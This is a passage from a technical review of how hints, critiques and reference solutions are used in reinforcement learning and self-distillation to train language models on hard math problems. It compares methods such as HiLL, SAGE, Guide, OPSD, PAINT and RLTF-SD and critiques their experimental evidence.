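A 50% success rate is also less informative when the hint already contains most of the solution, as Beliaev acknowledges. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* by looking for the opening that leads to traces most like the correct ones the model would write unaided. Up to a small bounded term, this opening maximizes d · S, where d is the probability that the model finishes correctly in a way that differs from the reference, and S is −log of the probability the model gives to the rest of the reference solution.

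If a long opening gives d = 0.9 and S = 20, and a short one gives d = 0.3 and S = 100, the products d × S are 18 and 30, so the short opening is better even though it succeeds a third as often. A method based on this rule had the highest pass@12 of the methods compared, 67.3% for Qwen3-4B and 70.0% for Qwen3-8B, but not the highest average accuracy.

### Training on the unhinted prompt instead

Off-Context GRPO, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, samples with the hint but computes the loss under the unhinted prompt. Like Guide, it corrects for the difference with an importance weight on each token. When they left out this correction, training collapsed.

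In theory, the correction cancels most of the hint's benefit. If a problem's success rate is 0.1% without the hint and 50% with it, a hinted success keeps only 0.2% of its credit on average, while the penalty for a failure roughly doubles. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average update equals that of unhinted training, which is close to zero for a problem the model almost never solves. The hint can make the update less noisy, but it can't increase its average size.

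However, the implementation weights each token separately, not the whole trace. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less probable without the hint, each keeps 99% of its credit, but the correct weight for the whole trace would be 0.004%. This approximation is probably why the model can learn from hinted successes.

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 problems, each of which it had failed 64 times. They revealed the smallest share of the solution (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%) that led to a success in eight attempts. At 100%, the model only has to rephrase the solution, so the hint is no longer partial. They chose a separate set of hard problems for each of two smaller models. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks, over three runs for the 7B model and one run for each of the others.

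| Training | Prompt in the loss for hinted attempts | 7B | 3B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.8% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| PrefixRL | Hinted | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| POPE | Hinted | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO | Unhinted | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

Off-Context GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 3.9 points on the 7B model, and two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, a set of Chinese college entrance questions. Ordinary GRPO also appears to have trained only on the unhinted problems, which would give it half as many attempts over the same number of passes.

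The comparison with POPE is closer, because both methods used the same hinted and unhinted prompts. But those prompts include an instruction not to repeat, copy or paraphrase a partial solution, much like the one that weakened transfer in POPE's own experiment. The 1.4-point lead may therefore be partly due to prompts that put POPE at a disadvantage. Still, the result could explain why Liao and colleagues found the opposite, since their unhinted loss apparently had no importance weight.

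Agrawal and colleagues also replaced the solution openings with written hints, which ranged from comments on the failed attempt to a paraphrase of the full solution. On the same three benchmarks, written hints chosen before training gave about the same average score as ordinary GRPO, while solution openings chosen the same way raised the average by 3.9 points. When the trainer chose the hints during training, written hints raised it by 1.8 points and solution openings by 3.0. Hints from a stronger model raised it by only 1.1.

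These gains are only roughly comparable, because the tests of written hints used each run's best checkpoint and had a slightly higher GRPO baseline (28.5%). Results with fixed written hints also varied widely between runs. A solution opening is correct, whereas a 7B model may make mistakes when writing its own hints, but this difference wouldn't explain why a stronger model's hints did no better.

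## Hints written for a particular failure: HiLL

POPE's hints are solution openings, which are the same whatever the model got wrong. Nath and colleagues used hints written in advance in their method, Guide, but suggested in 2025 that later methods could aim hints at the specific errors a model makes. Xia and colleagues did this in April 2026 with HiLL (Hint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which trains two models at once, a solver and a hint writer that reads the solver's failures.

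### From a failed trace to a hint

1. The solver attempts each problem eight times. If any attempt succeeds, the problem goes through ordinary GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, the hint writer reads the problem, the reference solution and one failed trace picked at random. It writes four candidate hints, each after a short analysis of what went wrong.
3. The solver makes eight new attempts with each hint.
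4. The trainer scores the hints and replaces the eight failed attempts with the eight made under the best hint. GRPO then updates the solver, keeping the hint in the prompt.
5. A separate GRPO update trains the hint writer by comparing the scores of its four hints.

The instructions limit a hint to three sentences. It may point to a theorem, a structural property, another way to represent the problem, or an intermediate goal. It must not give the final answer, specific numerical values, formulas with the numbers filled in, or the results of intermediate steps. A hint scores −0.2 if it leaks the answer or a key calculation, is badly formatted, or is too long for the prompt.

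In the background section, the hint that suggests factoring follows these rules, but the one that writes out the factors breaks them. Xia and colleagues don't explain how the trainer detects leaks, and one of their examples contains a leak. The problem gives a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and asks for the shorter diagonal. The hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 "yielding a result just above 25". The 12 is an intermediate result (33 − 21), and the diagonal is exactly 25. Searching the hint for the answer would have caught this.

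### The hint writer's reward

The score of a valid hint is the product of two terms:

R = [1 − p_h^8 − (1 − p_h)^8] · exp(−r/T)

The first term, signal creation, is the chance that a group of eight hinted attempts contains both successes and failures, where p_h is the share of hinted attempts that succeeded. It is 0.99 when four of the eight attempts succeed, 0.66 when one does, and zero when none or all do. The second term, signal transfer, shrinks as the successful attempts depend more on the hint. The variable r is hint reliance, averaged over the correct hinted traces and divided by their length in tokens. The trainer counts negative values of r as zero. The constant T is 0.3, so with four successes and r = 0.1, the hint scores 0.99 · 0.72 = 0.71.

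Without the transfer term, training would not favor the hint "try factoring" over the finished factoring, as long as both led to mixed results. The term made hints shorter and less mathematical. In one problem, the solver had to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With the term, the hint writer used 18 words to suggest writing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. Without it, the hint writer used 108 words to define the coordinates and set up the equations. The solver succeeded in one of eight attempts with the short hint and three of eight with the long one.

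The solver's prompt also affects how much the solver relies on the hint. Xia and colleagues add the hint directly after the problem, because introducing it with "Here is a hint to help you" led the solver to write phrases like "Given the hint", which are improbable when there is no hint.

### The bound on unaided success

The theory behind the transfer term uses reliance over the whole trace, not per token. Let p be the solver's success rate without the hint. The probability of any correct trace y is the probability of succeeding times the probability of y among the successes:

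π(y | x, h) = p_h · P_h(y | correct)

π(y | x) = p · P(y | correct)

Dividing the first line by the second, taking logarithms and averaging over the correct hinted traces gives

reliance = log(p_h / p) + KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[P_h(y | correct) / P(y | correct)]. It measures how far the correct solutions written with the hint differ from those the model would write without it. It is zero when the two distributions match and is never negative, so reliance is at least log(p_h / p). Rearranging gives the bound:

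p ≥ p_h · exp(−reliance)

If half the hinted attempts succeed and reliance is 1, the model must already solve the problem at least 18% of the time without the hint. If reliance is 5, that minimum drops to 0.3%.

The bound relates the same model's success rates with and without the hint, both before the update. It indicates how well the model can already do without the hint, but not whether training on the hinted attempts will improve it. Xia and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a guarantee that hinted success transfers to the unhinted problem.

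It also implies that low reliance is impossible on very hard problems. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, reliance is at least log 500, or 6.2. A reliance of 1 with the same hinted success rate would mean an unaided rate of at least 18%, and a model with that rate fails eight times in a row at most 20% of the time. HiLL gives hints only after eight failures, so such problems would mostly provide a training signal without it. Across problems, preferring low reliance therefore favors those the model can already nearly solve.

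For a single problem, p is fixed, so a hint can have lower reliance just because it works less well. Suppose p is 0.1%. A hint that raises success to 50% and leads to exactly the solutions the model would write without it, with a KL of 0, has a reliance of 6.2. A hint that raises success to only 12.5% and leads to less natural solutions, with a KL of 1, has a lower reliance of 5.8. The KL term alone would be a better measure of how natural the solutions are. It is also the only part of the bound that differs between hints, since p_h · exp(−reliance) equals p · exp(−KL).

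### What the per-token average changes

HiLL divides reliance by the length of the trace so that long solutions don't look more dependent on the hint just because of their length. The bound doesn't cover this average. A 1,000-token trace with an average reliance of 0.01 has a total reliance of 10. For a hint that works half the time, the bound guarantees only that the unaided success rate is at least 0.002%, while the transfer term is 0.97.

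Averaging can also hide the dependence that the transfer term is supposed to penalize. Suppose a hint supplies one step that the solver would find without help once in a thousand attempts, and the rest of a 1,000-token trace is equally likely with or without the hint. The total reliance is 6.9, or 0.0069 per token, which lowers the hint's score by about 2%. An approximate answer in a hint, as in the trapezoid example, could escape the penalty for the same reason.

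Differences in reliance must be much larger to change which hint wins. A hint that works once in eight attempts outscores one that works four times only if its reliance is at least 0.12 lower per token. Over 1,000 tokens that is a difference of 124, so the losing hint has a total reliance of at least 124. At that level the bound gives no practically useful guarantee. The transfer term is therefore better understood as a penalty on hints that change the wording of the whole solution. Such a penalty may still be useful, but the support for it comes from the experiments.

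### Results against GRPO and fixed hints

Xia and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and took the results for the other methods from Liao and colleagues, who had used the same problems. Scaf-GRPO gives hints from a stronger model, here GPT-5.2, when all attempts fail. In SAGE, Liao and colleagues' method, the solver writes its own hints. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on two broader tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

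| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, broader | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 22.5% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL without the transfer term | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

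HiLL beat GRPO on mathematics by 2.7 points with Llama and 3.1 with Qwen. Removing the transfer term lowered the scores by 0.9 and 1.5 points, and reliance then climbed steadily during training instead of staying low. With Llama, all three values of T that Xia and colleagues tried beat leaving the term out. These results are reasonable evidence that the penalty helps, although they don't report how much results varied between runs. They also didn't try penalizing the length of the hints, which might have had much the same effect.

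HiLL used much more computation than GRPO in this comparison. Each training step took about 3.8 times as long as GRPO's with Llama and 2.6 times as long with Qwen. On a failed problem, the solver makes 32 more attempts, and the trainer then chooses the best of four groups. If the solver succeeded 1% of the time without a hint, another 32 attempts without one would include at least one success 28% of the time. Nobody ran GRPO with that many extra attempts, so some of HiLL's 3-point lead may come from the extra sampling and the selection.

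The hint writer also started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is much better at mathematics than either solver. In *Teach to Learn*, discussed below, an outside team reran HiLL with the weaker Llama-3.2-1B. The model averaged 5.7% on nine benchmarks after HiLL, 5.4% after GRPO and 4.5% before training. The gain over GRPO almost disappeared, though a model that fails nearly everything may be too weak for a fair test.

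### Does reading the failed trace help?

HiLL's distinctive feature is that it writes hints for a particular failure, but Xia and colleagues never tested it without the failed trace in the hint writer's prompt. The nearest comparison in their results is with SAGE, whose hints come from the problem and the reference solution alone. Without the transfer term, HiLL scored 0.2 points below SAGE with Llama and 0.4 above it with Qwen. Together, reading the failure, training a separate hint writer and choosing among four hints therefore added almost nothing to SAGE's scores. This may be partly because a single randomly chosen trace doesn't always contain the solver's usual mistake.

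Yue, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis more directly in *MENTOR*. When all four attempts at a problem fail, Qwen3-32B reads them and the correct answer, then summarizes the misconception in a few keywords. It then writes a hint based on the keywords and the failed traces, and a final stage checks and revises the hint. In one example, the question is whether some nowhere dense set of real numbers is not an F-sigma set (a countable union of closed sets). All four attempts gave the answer no, and the diagnosis was that the solver had confused the two properties. With a hint to think about how the properties are related, three of the four new attempts gave the correct answer, yes.

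| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% |
| Scaf-GRPO, hints not based on the failures | 83.8% |
| MENTOR | 87.7% |
| MENTOR without the diagnosis | 83.2% |
| MENTOR with the diagnosis itself as the hint | 83.0% |
| MENTOR without checking and revision | 85.4% |

Removing the diagnosis erased nine tenths of MENTOR's lead over GRPO. This suggests that a separate diagnosis step helps a lot, but it doesn't measure the value of access to the failure, because the model writing the hint still received the failed traces. Giving the solver only the diagnosis was no better, probably because being told that it had confused two ideas didn't help it find the right approach. The average also puts about 72% of its weight on one test, a set of 2,500 held-out problems from the training dataset. MENTOR beat GRPO by 6.2 points on that test but by only 0.2 on MATH-500.

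### SAGE: hints from the solver itself

In SAGE, from February 2026, the solver reads the reference solution and writes its own hints at three levels of detail, without needing a second model or a failed trace. The general formulation draws the level at random, but in the version Liao and colleagues tested, the trainer starts without a hint and raises the level until an attempt succeeds.

One problem asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The level 1 hint is to write both numerals as expressions in b. Level 2 states that b + 7 must divide 9b + 7 and suggests combining the two expressions to cancel b. Level 3 gives the subtraction, (9b + 7) − 9(b + 7) = −56, so the solver only has to find the divisors of 56. The possible bases are 21 and 49, which sum to 70.

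An experiment by Liao and colleagues separates the effect of hints from that of extra sampling better than the HiLL comparisons do. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 4,500 problems that it had never solved during an earlier training run. In every version, the model made 32 attempts per problem at each step, and the hint level was fixed in advance. After up to 200 steps, average accuracy was 54.1% without hints and between 54.9% and 57.1% with them, depending on the level and on who wrote the hint, so the hints themselves added roughly 1 to 3 points.

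The same experiment tested whether hints should change as the solver learns. In a longer run at level 2, hints the solver rewrote throughout training gave 58.3%, compared with 55.4% for hints it had written before training and 56.5% for hints from GPT-5. Alternating among ten hints written before training closed about a third of the gap between the first two. So hints can be adapted to a model without reference to its mistakes, perhaps because the solver can more easily follow a plan in its current style. At level 3, however, rewriting the hints made almost no difference (57.1% against 57.0%).

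A lighter version of SAGE keeps much of its benefit and takes less time to train. It sets the hint level from the solver's success rate in the previous pass through the data. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way took 1.2 times as long as with GRPO, compared with 2.3 times for full SAGE. The lighter version scored 41.9% on mathematics, and full SAGE scored 42.3%.

### Guide: removing the hint from the loss

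HiLL and SAGE keep the hint in the prompt when computing the solver's loss, whereas Guide removes it and corrects for the difference with importance weights.

Nath and colleagues prove that, for small updates, Guide learns faster than GRPO if the hinted attempts do better than average. Unlike HiLL's bound, their theorem concerns the effect of an update. But the extra gain on each problem is proportional to p(1 − p)^k, where p is the unaided success rate and k is the number of attempts. With k = 8, a problem with a success rate of 11% contributes about 44 times as much as one with a rate of 0.1%, if the hinted attempts have the same advantage on both. If the model never succeeds unaided, the extra gain is zero. So although Guide computes the loss without the hint, the extra gain is still larger on problems the model already solves occasionally than on those it almost never solves.

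The results in longer runs were uneven. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% with Guide and 52.9% with GRPO. More than half of that gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where Guide scored 32.7% and GRPO 20.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Guide scored lower than GRPO on AIME 2024 (16.7% and 26.7%), and the averages were nearly equal (49.6% and 49.3%). Guide had a larger effect on the smaller model's pass@16, which rose from 68.4% to 72.2%.

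### When hinted practice stops helping

Even a good hint may hinder later training. *Teach to Learn* (2026) reports that giving Qwen3-8B several hints per failed problem made its unaided accuracy rise faster at first and then decline, while a single hint gave slower but continuing improvement. The paper attributes this to "hinted reward shift", in which hinted attempts keep producing a training signal and so take up a growing part of the update, even though they improve the wrong skill. As evidence, it shows that the updates from hinted and unhinted attempts often point in nearly unrelated directions. This is weak support, because in a model with billions of parameters, updates from different problems may be nearly unrelated even without hints.

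The proposed remedy, HATCH, gives hinted attempts less weight as the solver begins to succeed without hints. The weight depends on the ratio of all-wrong groups to all-wrong and mixed groups combined. If 60% of groups are all wrong and 20% are mixed, this ratio is 0.75, and it falls to 0.25 if the two shares later reverse. HATCH also trains the solver to write its own hints. It beat the best competing method by 1.0 point on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.3 points on Qwen3-8B.

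Conceptual hints may not transfer as widely as HiLL's reward assumes. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares GRPO without hints to GRPO with either pseudocode or the name of the key algorithmic idea, which is similar to "try factoring". The model reached about 60% on its training problems in 60 steps when given the name of the idea, 70 with pseudocode, and 170 without hints. Once all three models had learned the training problems equally well, they did about equally well on close variants, but the models trained with hints did worse on more distant ones.

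Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found a similar limit in physics. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems it almost never solved, supplying the physical setup in five ways, including as a hint. The help changed how the model behaved during training, but on new problems it gave no demonstrable advantage over plain reinforcement learning. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a gain as modest as HiLL's.

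## Training the unhinted model to imitate the hinted one

HiLL penalizes hint reliance. Self-distillation instead treats the gap between hinted and unhinted probabilities as something to learn from, and moves the unhinted probabilities toward the hinted ones at every token of an attempt:

1. The model, acting as the student, attempts the problem without a hint.
2. The same model, acting as the teacher, reads the problem, the hint and the student's attempt. At each position in the attempt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
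3. The trainer adjusts the student so that its probabilities at each position come closer to the teacher's.

### The loss at a single token

Let S_t(v) = π(v | x, y_<t) be the student's probability for token v at position t of its attempt y, and let T_t(v) = π(v | x, h, y_<t) be the teacher's. The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the attempt:

L = (1/|y|) · Σ_t Σ_v T_t(v) · log[T_t(v) / S_t(v)]

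The trainer treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets, so only the student changes.

In the remainder problem from the background section, suppose the student has reached the words "192 leaves remainder" and the hint is the correction of that step. The probabilities might be:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.124 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.989 |
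| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.035 |

The loss at this token is 0.83. The training step changes each candidate token's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is +0.60 for "3", −0.55 for "1" and −0.05 for "5". At earlier tokens, where the hint should make little difference, the loss should be close to zero.

Self-distillation gives the student a target at every token of every attempt, even when all eight attempts at a problem fail and GRPO provides no training signal. But nothing checks whether the teacher is right, so if the hinted model prefers a wrong token, the student learns to prefer it too.

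The student also can't learn to match the teacher fully. Suppose the student can't distinguish two problems, one that needs factoring and one that needs a substitution. The teacher is given the solutions and assigns the right method a probability of 0.9 each time. The student minimizes the loss by giving each method 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. It learns that both methods are worth trying, but not when to use each. *dOPSD* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhu and colleagues that similarly concludes that if hints are specific to each problem and missing at test time, the student can recover only a weak consensus of its hinted teachers.

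### OPSD: a teacher that sees the whole solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the hint is the complete reference solution. In its sample prompt, the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt also includes the solution, that the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14, followed by an instruction for the teacher to solve the problem using its own approach. This instruction is meant to make the student's attempt read as a natural continuation of the teacher's prompt.

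The experiments used three Qwen3 models, trained on mathematics problems with one attempt per problem. Each attempt stopped after 1,024 tokens, whether or not it had reached an answer. Allowing 4,096 tokens brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the teacher and student agree more once much of the solution is written. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

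| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, best checkpoints | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5% | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| OPSD, best checkpoints | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

The same solutions that made the models worse under SFT improved them under OPSD, which supports training on the student's own text. But the gain is large only for the smallest model. The best-checkpoint rows use the best result for each competition separately, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. After a fixed 100 steps, the 4B model had gained only 0.2 points.

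OPSD's clearest advantage over GRPO is that it needs less compute. GRPO needed eight attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, and with the 1.7B model, more than half of its batches soon provided no training signal.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the teacher and student differed more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones. In the 1.7B model, the average divergence was 0.85 on words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", and 0.14 on mathematical tokens. In the 8B model, the figures were 0.79 and 0.06. To keep stylistic words from dominating the loss, they capped how much any one candidate token could add to it. Without the cap, the 1.7B model's accuracy fell during training.

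The teacher also had Qwen3's thinking mode on, while the student wrote its attempts with it off, so some of OPSD's gain could come from imitating the thinking mode rather than from the solution. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a teacher without a reference, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) includes one with wrong solutions. The next section covers such controls.

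The direction of the divergence also mattered. The loss above weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher gives high probability. Training with this loss for 50 steps raised the 1.7B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9%. The reverse version, which weights by the student's probability, reached only 37.5% and then fell below the starting accuracy.

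Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher can't help with a problem that is too hard for the model even when the model is given the solution. Self-distillation doesn't need a successful attempt, but the model still has to understand the hint.

### PAINT: hiding the end of the solution

In *PAINT*, Tan and Hong (2026) turned OPSD's complete solution back into a partial hint. They argue that a teacher with the whole solution commits too strongly to one way of solving the problem, so their method hides the end of the solution. In one example, the problem asks how many ordered pairs of positive integers satisfy 1/a + 1/b = 1/6. The partial solution shows the teacher that this is equivalent to (a − 6)(b − 6) = 36 but omits the last step, which is to count the nine positive divisors of 36.

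The trainer hides a share of the reference solution equal to 0.30 + 0.10α, where α is the fraction of the solution's formulas, key numbers and final answer that also appear in the student's attempt. If the attempt contains half of them, the trainer hides 35% of the solution. PAINT also moves the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the student's at the 3% of positions where the teacher is most uncertain relative to the student.

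PAINT averaged 44.5%, 64.4% and 66.9% on the three models, which is 1.1, 0.8 and 2.1 points above OPSD's best checkpoints. All the baseline scores are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published, so Tan and Hong may not have rerun OPSD.

They also varied the hidden part, using Qwen3-1.7B and leaving out the adjustment to the teacher's probabilities.

| Part of the solution hidden | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
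|---|---|
| None | 57.2% |
| Last 25% | 57.8% |
| Last 50% | 56.9% |
| Last 75% | 55.8% |
| Last 30–40%, depending on overlap | 58.6% |
| The same amount from the middle | 57.8% |
| The same amount from the beginning | 56.1% |

The best setting produced five more correct attempts than the full solution, out of 360 (12 attempts at each of 30 problems). That difference is too small to show that giving the teacher a partial solution works better than giving it the full one.

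OPSD kept most of its gain even when three quarters of the solution was hidden. The untrained model scored 51.5%, and OPSD raised that by 5.7 points with the full solution and by 4.3 points with only the first quarter. Either the opening contains most of what helps the teacher, or much of the gain doesn't depend on the solution's content. Hiding the beginning reduced the gain more than hiding the end, which slightly favors the first explanation.

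If the first explanation is right, self-distillation would suit a supervisor who has only the start of a solution. OPSD never checks the student's answer, so with a fixed opening as the hint, nobody needs to know how the solution ends. (PAINT's own rule does need the complete solution, to measure the overlap.)

### RLTF-SD: imitating a second attempt

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the hinted model write a new attempt instead of scoring the old one. In its method, RLTF-SD, the model attempts a problem, and a critic model comments on the attempt in under 200 words. The model then tries again with its first attempt and the critique in the prompt. Training makes the model more likely to produce the successful second attempts when given only the problem.

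Let x be the problem, x′ the prompt with the first attempt and critique, and y′ the second attempt. If R is the reward and b is the mean reward of the first attempts, the self-distillation update follows the direction

E[(R(y′) − b) · ∇ log π(y′ | x)], with y′ sampled from π(· | x′)

The trainer adds ordinary reinforcement learning updates for both attempts.

Subtracting the mean reward of the first attempts is one of two choices that keep this update useful. GRPO would subtract the mean reward of the second attempts. If the critiques led to all correct second attempts, every advantage would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from those attempts. With the first attempts as the baseline, and a quarter of them correct, each correct second attempt gets an advantage of +0.75.

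The other choice is to leave out the importance weight. This weight is the product of the per-token ratios, and over a long trace it varies so much that a few attempts can dominate the update. Song and colleagues found that training with importance weights was unstable, even with clipping, and got their best results without the weights.

This contradicts the results for Guide and Off-Context GRPO, which both had trouble without a correction for the hint. The results may differ because the methods penalize failed attempts differently. GRPO's normalization can give a failed hinted attempt a large penalty, and lowering the probability of text that is already improbable without the hint can destabilize a model. In RLTF-SD, the penalty for a failed second attempt is only b, which is close to zero on hard problems.

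Failed second attempts still contribute something. Fine-tuning only on the successful ones, much as SPEAR's Feedback SFT baseline does, gave worse results.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, with the larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. The table shows accuracy on first attempts, which the model makes without a critique. In the "GRPO, both attempts" column, the model practiced using critiques and earned rewards for both attempts, but did not train to imitate the second one.

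| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, both attempts | RLTF-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Shortest Path (routes through a grid) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| MATH-500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% |

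On two of the three puzzles, training with critiques improved the model's first attempts only when the model also learned to imitate its second attempts. On competition mathematics, RLTF-SD beat the better version of GRPO by only about 2 points.

The critique's content mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced it with a sentence stating only whether the answer was right, RLTF-SD did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH-500. But the critiques could reveal a great deal. In one grid puzzle, the learner concluded that no route existed, and the critique listed every cell of a route to the destination. The critic had no reference solution, so it must have found the route itself. Part of the gain therefore comes from the critic, a model about 29 times the learner's size, solving the problem.

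A companion method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique of its own attempt instead of imitating the hinted attempt. It beat RLTF-SD on all three puzzles and scored 56.7% and 63.6% on MATH-500.

### A critique aligned with the solver's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, went back to a teacher that only scores the student's text, and varied what it reads. They trained Qwen3-1.7B in three ways:

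- GRPO, without a hint
- self-distillation with the reference solution as the hint, as in OPSD
- self-distillation with a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt as the hint

A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques after reading the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. If the attempt's answer was wrong, QwQ-32B was instructed to copy the student's steps up to the first error, rewrite the wrong step in the student's style, and continue from there to the final answer. InT, by contrast, stops at the replaced step.

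The problems came from the mathematics dataset OpenMathReasoning. Kara and Ersoy kept only those that the student solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts but a much larger model usually solved. This left 282 problems for training and 30 for testing, with 12 attempts at each test problem.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Problems with the right majority answer | Problems solved at least once |
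|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward (GRPO) | 19.72% | 8 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 13 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Aligned critique | 35.83% | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The critique leads GRPO by 16.11 points in average accuracy and the reference solution by 5.27 points, or 19 more correct attempts out of 360. Each score is also the best of several checkpoints, apparently chosen using the test problems, so the size of both leads is uncertain.

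The comparison with GRPO has another problem. Kara and Ersoy describe seven passes through the training problems for every method, but GRPO would have made only about one by step 70, the last checkpoint in the comparison. It made eight attempts per problem with the same batch size of 32, so each step covered only four problems. Even so, the gap between self-distillation and GRPO had narrowed to around 8 points by the end of training.

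For a wrong attempt, the critique includes a complete corrected solution with the final answer, so it isn't a partial hint either. The experiment therefore compares two forms of full solution and doesn't show whether an aligned critique that stopped at the corrected step would work as well.

### Where each hint pushes

To explain the difference, Kara and Ersoy looked at the advantage of each token the student wrote:

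A_t = log π(y_t | x, h, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

A positive advantage means the hint made the token more probable, so training reinforces that token. In the worked example above, the wrong remainder "1" has an advantage of log(0.05/0.60) = −2.48. The sum of these advantages over a whole trace is the hint reliance from HiLL, except that HiLL measures it on traces written with the hint.

A reference solution can lower the probability of correct steps. For the remainder problem, a reference might work with remainders throughout: 6 leaves the same remainder as −1 and 8 the same as 1, so the product leaves the same remainder as 4 · (−1) · 1 = −4, which is 3. A student that starts with "n = 7k + 2" is also right, but a teacher given the reference might assign "7k" a probability of 0.30 where the student assigned 0.60, an advantage of −0.69. A teacher given a critique that repeats "n = 7k +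 2" might assign "7k" a probability of 0.95, an advantage of +0.46. Either teacher would still give the wrong remainder a lower probability than the student did.

The traces that Kara and Ersoy plotted follow this pattern. With the reference solution, advantages were mostly negative throughout the attempt, even when it was correct. With the critique, they were positive on the correct steps and sharply negative just after the error. These are a few selected traces, so they don't show how often the explanation holds.

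Much of the effect comes from copying. Language models tend to repeat text that already appears in their prompt, so the critique's wording determines what the teacher favors:

- When the critic repeated the wrong step and then corrected it, the advantages were overwhelmingly positive, and training would have reinforced the error.
- When the critic only confirmed that the steps were correct, without repeating them, the teacher lowered the probability of correct steps, much as it did with a reference solution.
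- When the critic copied the correct steps and replaced the wrong one, the advantages separated the two.

When an attempt ran out of space without making progress, the critic had few steps to keep, so it wrote a new solution. The advantages then resembled those from a reference solution. The benefit of alignment may therefore disappear on the hardest problems, where the student's attempts contain few steps worth keeping.

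Copying also means a positive advantage reflects the critic's verdict, right or wrong. Kara and Ersoy print two full critiques, and both are doubtful. In the first, the student had to find every function satisfying an equation. It found the right one, but its proof that there were no others relied on an unsupported claim about binary representations. The critic marked every step as correct and copied the attempt, which makes the bad argument more probable. In the second, the student had to say how many solutions 2x + 3y = 763 has, and correctly answered that there are infinitely many integer solutions. The reference answer of 127 covers only non-negative solutions, so the critic marked the student wrong for ignoring a condition that isn't in the problem.

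The reference solution may also have done worse simply because Kara and Ersoy removed the cap that Zhao and colleagues use to limit the influence of style. Removing it does the most harm when the hint is a reference solution in unfamiliar wording, so their version of OPSD may be weaker than the original. A stronger test of alignment would keep the cap and give the teacher a critique of a different attempt at the same problem. The critic and the amount of information would stay the same, and only the match with the student's steps would change.

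### Why OPSD collapsed in the SPEAR experiments

Lee and colleagues used OPSD as a baseline for SPEAR, and they attribute its collapse to the poor or badly formatted text that small models write after reading a hint. But the teacher in OPSD doesn't write any text as Zhao and colleagues describe the method, and *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) also describes a teacher that only evaluates the student's output. The explanation can still hold in a modified form, because the teacher's probabilities may favor bad formatting. For example, if the hinted model gives the required "Answer:" line a low probability, every training step pushes the student to leave it out.

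Small size can't be the whole explanation, since OPSD's largest gain was on a 1.7B model, which is smaller than SPEAR's Llama3.2-3B. The setups differ in several other ways:

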